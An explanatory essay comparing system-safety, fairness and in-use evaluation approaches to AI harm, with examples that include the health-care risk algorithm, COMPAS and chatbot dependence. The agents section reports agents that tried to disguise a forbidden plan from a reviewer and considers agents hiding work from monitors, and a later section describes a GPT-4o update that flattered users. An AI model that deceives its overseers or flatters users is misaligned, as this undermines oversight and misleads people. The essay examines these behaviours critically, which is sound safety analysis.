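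The two methods were STPA and the older Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, engineers list the ways each part can fail, score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, and multiply the three scores. A burst tyre that scores 8, 3 and 2 gets 48. Engineers start with the failures that have the highest totals. Khlaaf considers FMEA unsuitable for AI because it was built around random hardware failures.

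The practitioners strongly agreed that both methods would bring useful structure to a messy job. They liked that STPA starts from losses and includes people as well as software. They also saw obstacles, since product teams earn credit for launches and ethics reviews are often optional. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Several practitioners doubted that either method could handle a model with no defined application.

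These are first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, and the interviews left no time for proper feedback on STPA's fourth step. Rismani and colleagues note that safety engineering has greatly reduced accidents in aerospace and medical devices. They also report that regulation and organisational change accompanied its success in other industries, so it is hard to say how much the method itself contributed.

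*Unsafe at any AUC* is more optimistic. It cites Delfos and colleagues' (2024) study of machine learning in the Dutch public sector as one of several signs that a systems approach is making AI more suitable for high-stakes use.

More recent work has applied STPA to the most capable models. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, ran it on a published argument for the safety of an AI system under human control, and concluded that it can find causes of harm that a less structured analysis may miss. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, give a fuller example. They imagined a typical leading developer, pieced together from companies' public documents, whose coding agent writes changes to the company's own software. Their analysis runs like this:

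- **Loss:** people at the company lose control over its infrastructure or code.
- **Hazard:** the safeguards no longer match what the model can do.
- **Control structure:** a safety and security team oversees the engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and the agent changes the code.
- **Unsafe control action:** the safety team shuts the agent down too late, after it has already produced something harmful.
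- **Scenarios:** the team sees the problem but has to wait for approval, or the warning is stuck in a queue.

No component has broken in either scenario. Testing the model alone would not reveal the problem, because the delay is in the company's procedures.

Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods. When they checked published safety policies for missing controls, they found a named role with authority to expand a model's deployment but no role with authority to reduce it. They also traced how good controls could weaken through ordinary use. For example, staff grant exceptions that nobody withdraws, and reviewers read the agent's explanation of its code before the code itself, so they tend to see what the explanation led them to expect.

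Carlucci and colleagues analysed an imaginary company and haven't confirmed that any of this happens in a real one. Other analysts might have drawn a different diagram, and a language model suggested some of the scenarios. The study is good evidence that STPA can generate specific, checkable worries about AI agents. It doesn't show whether acting on them would prevent harm, and only developers have the data to find out.

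### Is "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction?

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* is Roel Dobbe's response to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by 96 experts that concentrates on technical ways to reduce risk. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron because safety is a property of a system in use. Engineers have to start from what could go wrong in a particular setting, then work out what the model must and must not do. A general-purpose model has no particular setting, so its developer can't derive these requirements, and a claim that the model itself is safe has no clear meaning.

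Dobbe also takes a practical argument from Leveson, the "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limit like the strength of steel in a bridge, so developers keep adding functions and patches until the only limit is what people can understand. Nobody fully understands how large AI models work, and the companies that build products on them are even further removed from the design. For safety-critical work, he would often prefer a simpler model or no AI.

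The first argument is a sound objection to developers who call a model safe without saying for what use. But it doesn't follow that a system containing a general-purpose model must be unsafe. A hospital could use such a model only to draft discharge letters, require a doctor to check each one, and analyse the safety of that arrangement as it would any other. Khlaaf's approach is roughly this. She agrees that the number of possible uses makes a general model's risks intractable to assess, and proposes that developers specify an "operational design domain", a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. Analysts can then look for hazards within that domain.

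Dobbe could reply that the model remains inscrutable even in a narrow job, and that the doctor may become another moral crumple zone. His own weather example weakens this reply, since it shows people working safely with forecasts they know to be fallible. But a plausible mistake in a letter may be harder for a tired doctor to notice than an approaching storm is for a pilot, so the argument depends on whether someone in the system can catch the model's errors in time.

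Listing losses is fairly easy, even for an open-ended model. Carlucci and colleagues needed only six for their developer. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, allow for losses as large as economic collapse or human extinction, which would be unacceptable whatever the model was for. The second step, drawing the control structure, is harder. A chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager company and also helps a chemist plan experiments has no single structure to draw. Carlucci and colleagues avoided this difficulty by drawing the system boundary around the developer's own organisation. STPA therefore looks promising for AI agents inside a company and for products with a definite purpose, but much less so for a public chatbot taken as a whole.

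The losses that STPA guards against depend on who lists them. The six losses in the coding example are losses to the developer's stakeholders, and Carlucci and colleagues deliberately leave society's losses to a higher-level analysis. If the lender drew up its own list, it might leave out rejected borrowers, and STPA would then protect the lender but not them.

### What organisations failed to learn from earlier disasters

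In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Joshua Kroll and colleagues look at the organisations themselves. They reviewed research on past disasters and found that people had usually known about the danger beforehand but failed to act. They describe six "unlearned lessons" and match each one to a habit in AI companies.

| Lesson | Earlier case | Similar habit in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | Challenger: the launch went ahead although engineers had warned about the cold | Treating benchmark scores as proof of safety |
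| Bad incentives | Boeing 737 MAX: the company cited a subsystem's record on a different aircraft | Rewarding launches and giving safety reviewers no veto |
| Permanent rush | USS *Scorpion*: the US Navy cut safety work from an overhaul to get the submarine back sooner, and later lost it | Racing competitors and releasing test versions as infrastructure |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank: a stress test showed a danger, so the risk department changed its assumptions | Sidelining research on harm |
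| Safe parts, unsafe system | Chernobyl: operators insisted that they had followed procedure | Relying on filters and model certificates |
| Blame pushed downwards | The Uber crash: prosecutors charged the operator | Making a "human in the loop" responsible |

Kroll and colleagues warn managers not to treat a safety culture as something they can install. Appointing an official critic does little if nobody has to listen. In experiments, a devil's advocate had limited effect when colleagues knew the disagreement was an exercise. Sincere dissent can fail too, as it did when the Challenger engineers objected to the launch. A critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

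Their best positive example is the "error budget" that "site reliability engineers" at large internet companies agree with management in advance. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time, for example, can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, new features are delayed. Executives can still overrule the engineers, but the arrangement deliberately makes this difficult. It works because the two sides agree on the limit before anyone has a launch date to defend, and because downtime hurts the company. When the harm falls on outsiders instead, Kroll and colleagues expect that regulators will have to apply the pressure.

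A weakness of the six lessons is that they come from disasters. Many companies are always in a hurry and never have a disaster, so studying failures alone cannot show how much a rushed culture raises the risk. The lessons are still reasonable advice, since giving safety reviewers a veto is a small burden compared with a disaster, but they are less useful for predicting which AI company will have one.

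### Agents that act on their own, and extinction

Unlike a reactor, an AI agent might look for gaps in its operators' procedures. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues on automated alignment research, agents occasionally tried to disguise a forbidden plan from a reviewer. Such behaviour is a problem for system safety, which developed mostly from the study of machines and of people doing their best. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that their method for studying gradual decay has this problem, because it assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls.

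STPA works somewhat better here, because an analyst can model the agent as a controller with its own goal and picture of the world. The analyst can then include a scenario in which the agent hides its work from the monitor. But the analyst has to think of each scenario, and a capable agent may find one the analyst missed. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from adversaries. An agent that works against its own controls would require both. The organisational lessons apply more easily, because waiting for a signature delays a shutdown order whatever the agent's motives are.

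Kroll and colleagues would not take the argument much further. They reject existential-risk framings, meaning questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself or from hypothetical future inventions, especially when these draw attention away from how risk arises in real systems. But hazard analysis is meant to find disasters that have not happened yet. An engineer assessing a new reactor considers a meltdown even though that reactor has never had one, and Kroll and colleagues list limited imagination among the reasons organisations underestimate risk. Barrett and colleagues show that extinction can be listed as a loss like any other.

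Even with it on the list, an analyst still has to draw the control structure, which is mostly guesswork for a system that nobody has built. Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach would work for AI with human-level general ability or beyond, and say that there can be no evidence yet. They also haven't fully addressed systems with several agents or systems that improve themselves, which worry many AI safety researchers most.

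The two sides could agree on a good deal about coding agents already in use inside AI companies. Both would want to know who can stop such an agent, how quickly, and whether anyone has ever tried. They would still disagree about how much effort to put into preventing an unprecedented catastrophe. STPA cannot settle that disagreement, because the answer depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is, and Leveson left probabilities out of the method.

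## Fairness and justice: harm from whose interests a system serves

Researchers in fairness and justice start with the people whom a hazard analysis may leave out, such as the borrowers a lender turns away.

1. What do they study? An AI system, the institution that uses it and the people it affects, including people who never chose to deal with it.
2. Where does harm arise? In choices that suit whoever runs the system at the expense of people with less power, often along the lines of older inequalities.
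3. What counts as evidence? Comparisons of how different groups fare, outside audits, and testimony from the people affected.
4. What is the remedy? A better target or better data, where that is enough. Otherwise, a way to appeal, a change in the institution or a decision not to use the system.
5. Who must act? The developer, the organisation that buys the system, and public authorities that can compel both.

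### Health-care costs as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to help decide who needs one most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

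The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the cost of their care in the next. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put patients with scores in the top 3% forward for the programme and referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients had later costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Anyone who checked the software against the costs it was built to predict would have found almost nothing wrong.

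The problem came from training the software to predict cost. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Suppose two patients have the same four conditions. One sees several specialists and costs $9,000, while the other can't get time off work, misses appointments and costs $7,200. The software will rank the first patient higher, although the second is just as ill and probably has more need of a nurse who can arrange appointments.

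Obermeyer and colleagues list several likely reasons for the spending gap. Every patient in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still lack transport or childcare. Black patients also trust the health system less, for historical reasons, and some doctors perceive their pain differently. In a randomised trial Obermeyer and colleagues cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

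A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic referral, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of the group above the threshold. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

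That last figure became the study's best-known number, but it comes from a simulation that used patients' actual health, which no software can predict with certainty. Obermeyer and colleagues got a more realistic estimate by training three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in its top 3% |
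|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also made predictions of cost moderately less accurate, which matters to an insurer but hardly to a patient.

After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Changing the model's target to combine health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test of a revised model. The study ends with a plan to include the improvements in a future version and does not report whether more Black patients then received care.

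A technical alignment researcher could fairly call this a wrong objective, like the reward that left out the vase. But it was more than an oversight by the manufacturer, because saving money was one of the programme's purposes. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost, so the industry's own benchmark measured what mattered to the organisations paying for care. The error became visible only after someone asked about the patients' interests.

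### Why a fairness metric cannot settle the matter

Requiring every system to pass a single statistical test of fairness fails because a system can pass one test and fail another. Both sides were right in the dispute over COMPAS, software that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been labeled high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

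Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how. Her argument needs four quantities, each measured within one group:

- the base rate, *p*, is the share of people who reoffend;
- precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend;
- the miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag;
- the false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

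One equation connects them:

false-positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

Two invented groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%. In both, the tool has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (80% of them) | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone flagged (so that 80% are reoffenders) | 500 | 200 |
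| Non-reoffenders flagged | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The tool's flags are equally reliable in both groups, and it flags the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who would never reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

The gap can be closed only by making the groups unequal on another measure. To bring group A's rate down to 5% at the same precision, the tool would have to miss 80% of that group's reoffenders. To bring group B's rate up to 20% at the same miss rate, it would have to flag 160 innocent people alongside the 160 reoffenders, so only half of its flags in group B would be correct. No adjustment can make all three measures equal while the base rates differ, unless the tool makes no false accusations at all. In the COMPAS data, from Broward County, the base rates were 51% for Black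 defendants and 39% for white defendants.

How much the gap in error rates matters depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives flagged defendants the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. If those sentences were 18 and 6 months, non-reoffenders would get an average of 8.4 months in group A and 6.6 months in group B. If a flag instead brought help with housing or drug treatment, the same error rates would give group A's non-reoffenders more help than group B's. Because the mathematics is identical in both cases, Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

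The equation also takes the base rates as given. Courts and researchers measure recorded reoffending, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that recorded crime partly reflects how closely the police watch a group. If officers patrol one district twice as heavily as another, its residents may have a higher base rate without behaving any worse. A tool can satisfy a fairness metric perfectly on such records and still repeat the health-care software's error of accurately predicting the wrong thing.

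The metrics are still useful. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the number of chronic conditions among patients with equal scores, a metric they chose because they had first decided what the programme was for.

### Five ways to leave out the context

Computer scientists learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore whatever lies outside it. This habit, called abstraction, lets them reuse a method on many problems. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that abstraction misleads people who want fair outcomes, because fairness is a property of a court or a job market, not of the software used there. They describe five traps that abstraction can create.

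- In the framing trap, designers leave out part of the system that determines the outcome. A developer may guarantee that a risk score will keep racial disparity below a certain level, but the guarantee lapses if judges follow the score only some of the time.
- The portability trap is moving a tool to a setting it was not made for. French engineers designed generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa, partly because they hadn't considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity.
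- People fall into the formalism trap when they replace a contested idea with a formula. Some researchers turned an American guideline on hiring, the "80% rule", into a definition of discrimination. In law it is only a first step, after which an employer can argue that the test was necessary for the job.
- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a tool changes the people around it. Judges sentence for many reasons, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a score that measures only dangerousness may lead them to give dangerousness more weight.
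- The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must be a piece of technology. A court may want software to predict which defendants will miss a hearing, when many of them miss it because they are poor. Bus fares might do more good than a prediction.

In the health-care study, Obermeyer and colleagues avoided the first trap by checking whether doctors, who made many of the final decisions, corrected the scores. Black patients were 19.2% of those enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made that 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made it 26.9%. The doctors corrected a little of the bias, but too little for a hospital to rely on them as a safeguard.

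Selbst and colleagues reason from examples and earlier research on technology, and don't measure how often designers fall into each trap or how much harm follows. They concede that nobody can design for every social circumstance. Their practical advice is modest. They ask designers to include at least one social element within the boundary of the system, along with the technical ones, and to state clearly what a claim of fairness covers. A developer who followed this advice would test a risk score together with the judges who use it.

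### A taxonomy of harms

Unfair allocation is only one kind of harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and sorts the harms they describe into five types.

| Type of harm | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces demeaning or false ideas about a group | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly Black women |
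| Allocative | A group loses opportunities, money or services | A screening tool for child maltreatment amplifies existing bias against poor parents |
| Quality of service | A product works worse for some people | Speech recognition has a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's privacy or sense of control | A man uses a car's app to interfere with his former partner's air conditioning |
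| Societal | Damage builds up in politics, culture, the economy or the environment | Bots create the illusion that many people share a view |

These types can occur together. When speech recognition fails for someone, they may have to change how they talk, which is tiring and alienating. If an employer uses the same technology to screen video applications, that person may also miss out on a job.

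The taxonomy is meant for a practitioner who knows little about harm, and it works well for prompting questions a product team might otherwise miss. It can't rank those questions, because the number of articles about a harm depends on what researchers found interesting or could get funding for, and so isn't a measure of how common the harm is. Shelby and colleagues also warn that their sources mainly reflect European and North American outlooks and leave out much of the work of community campaigners. A team that treated the five types as complete could stop looking for other harms too soon.

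### Harms of production

Some harm occurs before anyone uses a system and would occur even if every output were accurate and fair. Shelby and colleagues classify most of this harm as societal, but they classify privacy harms as interpersonal.

People collect, label and rate the data that models learn from, and the literature describes exploitative practices and worsening conditions for some of these workers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard alignment method, relies on this kind of work. It can make a model more polite to its users without benefiting the people who rated its answers. Artists have a related complaint, since a model may capitalise on their ideas and make their work less profitable without clearly breaking copyright law.

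Consent forms are not enough to protect privacy. A company may collect data without informed consent, use data from one setting in another, or infer what a person never disclosed. In one well-known case, a retailer correctly inferred a daughter's pregnancy from shopping habits before her father knew about it. False inferences can also cause harm if people act on them. Deleting a dataset may not undo the harm, because copies of the data and conclusions drawn from it may have already spread.

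AI's environmental harms come from mining, energy and water use, and electronic waste. They tend to fall on different people from those who benefit. For example, people who live near a mine may never use the chatbot that its minerals made possible.

Shelby and colleagues give categories here but no totals, so their review can't show whether a particular model is worth its energy or labour costs. That judgement would also require an estimate of the model's benefits. The review does show why tests of a finished model are incomplete, since benchmark scores don't measure what data workers earned.

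Privacy can also conflict with other parts of the framework. The software did not use race, and Obermeyer and colleagues could find its racial bias only because the hospital had records of patients' race and health. They couldn't publish those records, so they released an artificial dataset instead. A rule against collecting sensitive data would protect patients from some abuses, but it would also make this kind of discrimination much harder to detect.

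### Audits, assessments, appeals and refusal

Outside auditors do not answer to the developer, and most can see only what a system produces. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney searched for people's names and found that advertisements with the word "arrest" appeared more often beside names common among Black Americans, but the cause of this disparity remained uncertain. Obermeyer and colleagues had the predictions, the data behind them and the software's target, so they could identify the cause of the disparity they studied and test a remedy.

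The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis, took no money from it and agreed to no limits on what they could publish. Afterwards they offered to help remove bias from other health-care algorithms for free, according to *Research Insights*, published by NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study.

The audit still depended on the manufacturer choosing to cooperate, and nothing in the study obliged its competitors to do the same. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted that the published results named neither the algorithm nor its developer. Eight of the largest American health insurers declined to comment. A patient who read the news therefore could not tell whether the same software had scored them.

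In an impact assessment, an organisation writes down, before a system goes into use, whom the system could hurt, how, and what the organisation will do about it. For the care programme, a hospital would have had to ask what a high score stood for and whether patients with equal scores were equally ill. The second question would have exposed the problem only if the hospital compared scores with medical records; an assessor who compared them with bills would have approved the software. Research that Rismani and colleagues cite found that companies often assess risks quickly and piecemeal, which makes it hard to connect a harm to the part of the system that causes it.

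Appeals let affected people supply information that the designers lacked. They work best when people know that a decision has gone against them, as the Dutch families accused of benefit fraud did. Appeals would have done little for the patients in the health-care study, because those whom the software ranked too low never heard about the programme and so didn't know there was a decision to appeal.

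The last option is not to build or buy the system. Selbst and colleagues think technology may be the wrong place to start when people still dispute what fairness means. When too little is known about the setting, they advise studying what might happen before introducing a tool, especially when the stakes are high, as in criminal justice. They reserve "heavy resistance" for settings too complex to model properly. They argue that people who start from the technology and work outwards never get a chance to ask whether it should exist.

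Refusing a system can also do harm, because the decision still has to be made. Without risk scores, judges rely on their own impressions and those of probation officers, which Selbst and colleagues say are full of potential for bias. A hospital without a scoring tool would still have more sick patients than nurses, so staff would still have to decide who gets their attention. Whether to refuse therefore depends on how the system compares with the existing process, and on whether people could correct that process more easily than the software.

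### Can justice become an engineering requirement?

Engineers can complain, with some reason, that this framework gives them too little to work with. They can't measure whether a system serves everyone's interests the way they can measure a car's braking distance. Research that Rismani and colleagues review describes practitioners who lack agreed definitions of key terms and struggle to turn principles into tasks. Trying to avoid the abstraction traps could make matters worse, since a team that must consider every judge, court and political dispute may never finish.

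Some demands for justice can be turned into requirements. "Patients with equal scores should be equally ill, whatever their race" is precise enough to test, and the manufacturer's revised model came much closer to meeting it. Obermeyer and colleagues needed enough knowledge of medicine to choose a better target for the model to predict, but they didn't need a new statistical technique.

Other harms have no engineering remedy. Shelby and colleagues write that technical fixes alone cannot cure sociotechnical harms, which also require social and cultural change. The healthcare study illustrates this. A better target stops low spending on Black patients from keeping them out of the programme, but it doesn't change the low spending itself. Patients who can't reach a clinic or don't trust its doctors will still get less care than equally ill people elsewhere. Hospitals, insurers and governments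 are responsible for changing that, and calling it an engineering problem would excuse them from doing so.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because "social change" doesn't specify what to do either. A critic who says a harm has no technical fix should be able to say who has to do what instead. The hospital, for example, might offer evening appointments, provide transport to the clinic or hire more Black doctors. Such measures can be costed and tested like any other, as the trial on Black doctors illustrates.

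### Does the "AI safety" banner weaken the case for justice?

Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, thinks the choice of words affects which remedies people can ask for. His essay *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023) followed the Biden administration's executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and a speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include harm to individuals and communities as well as threats to humanity. Many campaigners welcomed the wider definition, but Chen worried that it would hurt their cause.

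Chen's argument relies on a historical comparison from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs and spoke of a right to safety from "lawless violence". On Murakawa's account, this made *lawful* violence more legitimate. Reformers turned to modernising the police, the prisons grew, and activists could do little more than ask whether officials had followed fair procedures when they searched or imprisoned someone. Chen expects something similar from AI safety. Governments will require standards, audits and reports, but these will not disturb the endless data collection and declining worker power that he thinks make AI profitable.

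Chen accepts that AI should be safe and praises people who protect privacy and reduce bias, but he objects to letting the word "safety" define the whole debate. This differs from the more familiar complaint that long-term risks distract from present harm, because it would apply even if governments gave present harm all their attention.

His own institute, Data & Society, later published a reading list that supports an answer to him. The July 2024 list argued for a broader approach to AI safety and cited the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which had urged the new US AI Safety Institute to treat safety as "an expansive field" that included broader societal concerns. If governments are going to give safety institutes money and authority anyway, people who care about discrimination have good reason to claim a share, because staying outside would leave others to define safety.

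The health-care audit supports each side to some extent. It was the kind of technical auditing that Chen considers too narrow, and it removed most of a measured bias from a model that could affect millions of people. But it did not explain why so few patients could have a nurse, or why the industry had measured need by spending for so long.

Chen's historical case is a warning, but it can't show that the same will happen with AI. The police already had the power to use violence when reformers set out to improve them, whereas many AI systems are still proposals that someone can turn down. His worry is therefore strongest where an audit can only lead to an improved version of the same system, and much weaker where an auditor or regulator can also reject it.

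## Evaluation in use: harm from the interaction between people and AI

A health-care risk score has a single use, so an auditor who knows how a hospital uses it can work out whom it will harm. This is harder with a chatbot because its replies have no fixed use, and the same sympathetic message might help one person through a bad evening but encourage another to stop phoning friends. Researchers who evaluate AI in use therefore test how a model affects people as well as what it produces.

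1. What do they study? A model, the people who use it, and the society around them.
2. Where does harm arise? In how people use and respond to a model's output, and in effects that build up when millions of people do so.
3. What counts as evidence? Tests of the model, experiments with people, records of real use and statistics on whole populations.
4. What is the remedy? Testing at each of these levels, before and after release, with a real possibility that the results will delay, change or withdraw a product.
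5. Who must act? The model's developer, the companies that build products on it, and governments and independent researchers, who are better placed to study society.

### A fake photograph in three layers

In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the American stock market briefly fell. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a proposal from Google DeepMind (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), includes the episode among its examples of misinformation. It suggests testing for such harm in three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact.

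Capability tests, including tests for dangerous abilities, evaluate the model alone. For misinformation, evaluators can compare a model's statements with a reference such as Wikipedia, or ask people to check whether its sources support them. Images are harder to check because there is often nothing to compare them with. Whether content is fake is also a poor guide to harm, since a genuine photograph with a false caption may fool thousands of people and a fake video of a cat scuba diving will fool hardly anyone. Evaluators can measure an image's realism automatically, but some of these scores match human judgement poorly. At best, a capability test would have shown that a model could draw a convincing explosion, but it would not have shown whether a newsroom would believe the image.

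Testing how people interact with AI requires human participants, to find out, for example, whether they can spot a fake and whether seeing it changes their beliefs. Several studies that Weidinger and colleagues review found that AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-made misinformation. The same methods can test remedies, such as labelling false items on a platform. Readers may put more trust in items without a label, so labelling most fakes could make the remaining ones more convincing.

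Researchers test for systemic impact by looking for changes in society once many people have the technology. They can track trust in the news over several years or estimate how much online content is synthetic. One team compared places with different levels of access to a chatbot by their activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions.

Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. Weidinger and colleagues don't rank the layers, and they take from system safety the idea that context determines whether a capability causes harm. A hazard analysis lists the ways a harm could occur, while an evaluation tries to measure whether it occurs and how often.

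### What evaluators were testing

The DeepMind team collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. A later conference paper, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, puts the number at more than 200. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6% of the evaluations tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact, so only about a dozen covered effects on society as a whole.

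Three quarters of the evaluations dealt with text. The team found four for audio and none for video, although studies had suggested that people believe false video more readily than false text. Areas with many evaluations also had gaps. Of 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups, 14 covered gender and occupation, and none covered age, religion, disability or social class.

These figures probably understate how much testing with people happens. Companies have long tested products on users, but they do it to improve the product and seldom publish the results. The count also depended on what the team knew about.

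No later source gives a comparable breakdown by layer. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) covers 186 reports published at a model's release and 248 published later. It sorts them by type of social impact, so its results can't be compared directly with the 2023 percentages, but it still describes gaps in reporting and attributes them partly to developers' incentives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds a similar problem with AI agents. Systematic tests of their reliability are limited and lack common standards, and some faults, such as relying on outdated information, may appear only in real use. The imbalance evidently persists, but these sources don't show how much it has shrunk.

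### Four weeks with a chatbot

Emotional reliance on chatbots is a good test of the scheme because it exists only in people who have been talking to them, so it can't be found by examining the model alone.

The largest early experiment came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any topic the person chose). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

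People who used the voices initially seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, but this advantage faded among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than conversations on topics they chose freely, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. Across all the groups, people who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable.

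The finding about heavy use is the most alarming of these and also the weakest evidence of cause. Fang and colleagues chose the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer. Every group also had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatbots make people lonelier than having no chatbot would. It does show that design choices can have effects that are hard to predict, since talking about personal matters went with lower dependence, which few people reading transcripts would have expected.

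### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The company's own explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had been keeping flattery in check. The new version did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The tests it used to approve releases did not include a specific one for sycophancy.

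OpenAI had tested the update on people, but it measured whether they liked the model, and people like flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) shows how misleading this measure can be. It found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives, a flattering model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

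Cheng and colleagues controlled how much the model flattered people, so their study provides stronger evidence of causation than the link between heavy use and loneliness. But they mostly measured what people said they would do, asking them soon after one exchange, and did not track whether participants lost friends over the following year.

Flattery is a fault in the model, and technical alignment researchers can reduce it with better training. Agents in the automated alignment study by Chen and colleagues reduced sycophancy in small models. But a developer who judges the repair by user ratings may undo it, as OpenAI did by accident. Someone has to study the people being flattered to know how much flattery is too much.

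### What a lawsuit can and cannot establish

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.ai over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, that February. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) summarises her claims. She alleges that he became obsessed with a chatbot, that long daily conversations isolated him and worsened his depression, and that the chatbot manipulated him into taking his life. She accuses the company of negligence and deceptive trade practices. Character.ai expressed condolences and denied the allegations.

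These are allegations that one side wrote to win a case. Even a full record of one boy's conversations can't show what would have happened to him without a chatbot. The experiments do not confirm her account either. Fang and colleagues studied adults for four weeks and measured loneliness and dependence, not suicide.

Evidence about the worst outcomes has to come from case records, including those that a court can make a company hand over, and from monitoring of real use. Experiments cannot provide it, because no ethics committee would let researchers assign a depressed child to months of intense conversation with a chatbot.

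Monitoring also detects problems too rare to show up in a trial. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. A sample of 981 users would be expected to include one or two of them. The estimate comes from OpenAI's analysis of its own data, and attachment is not always harmful, but no outside researcher could have produced a better figure.

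### A variable for how well people and machines fit together

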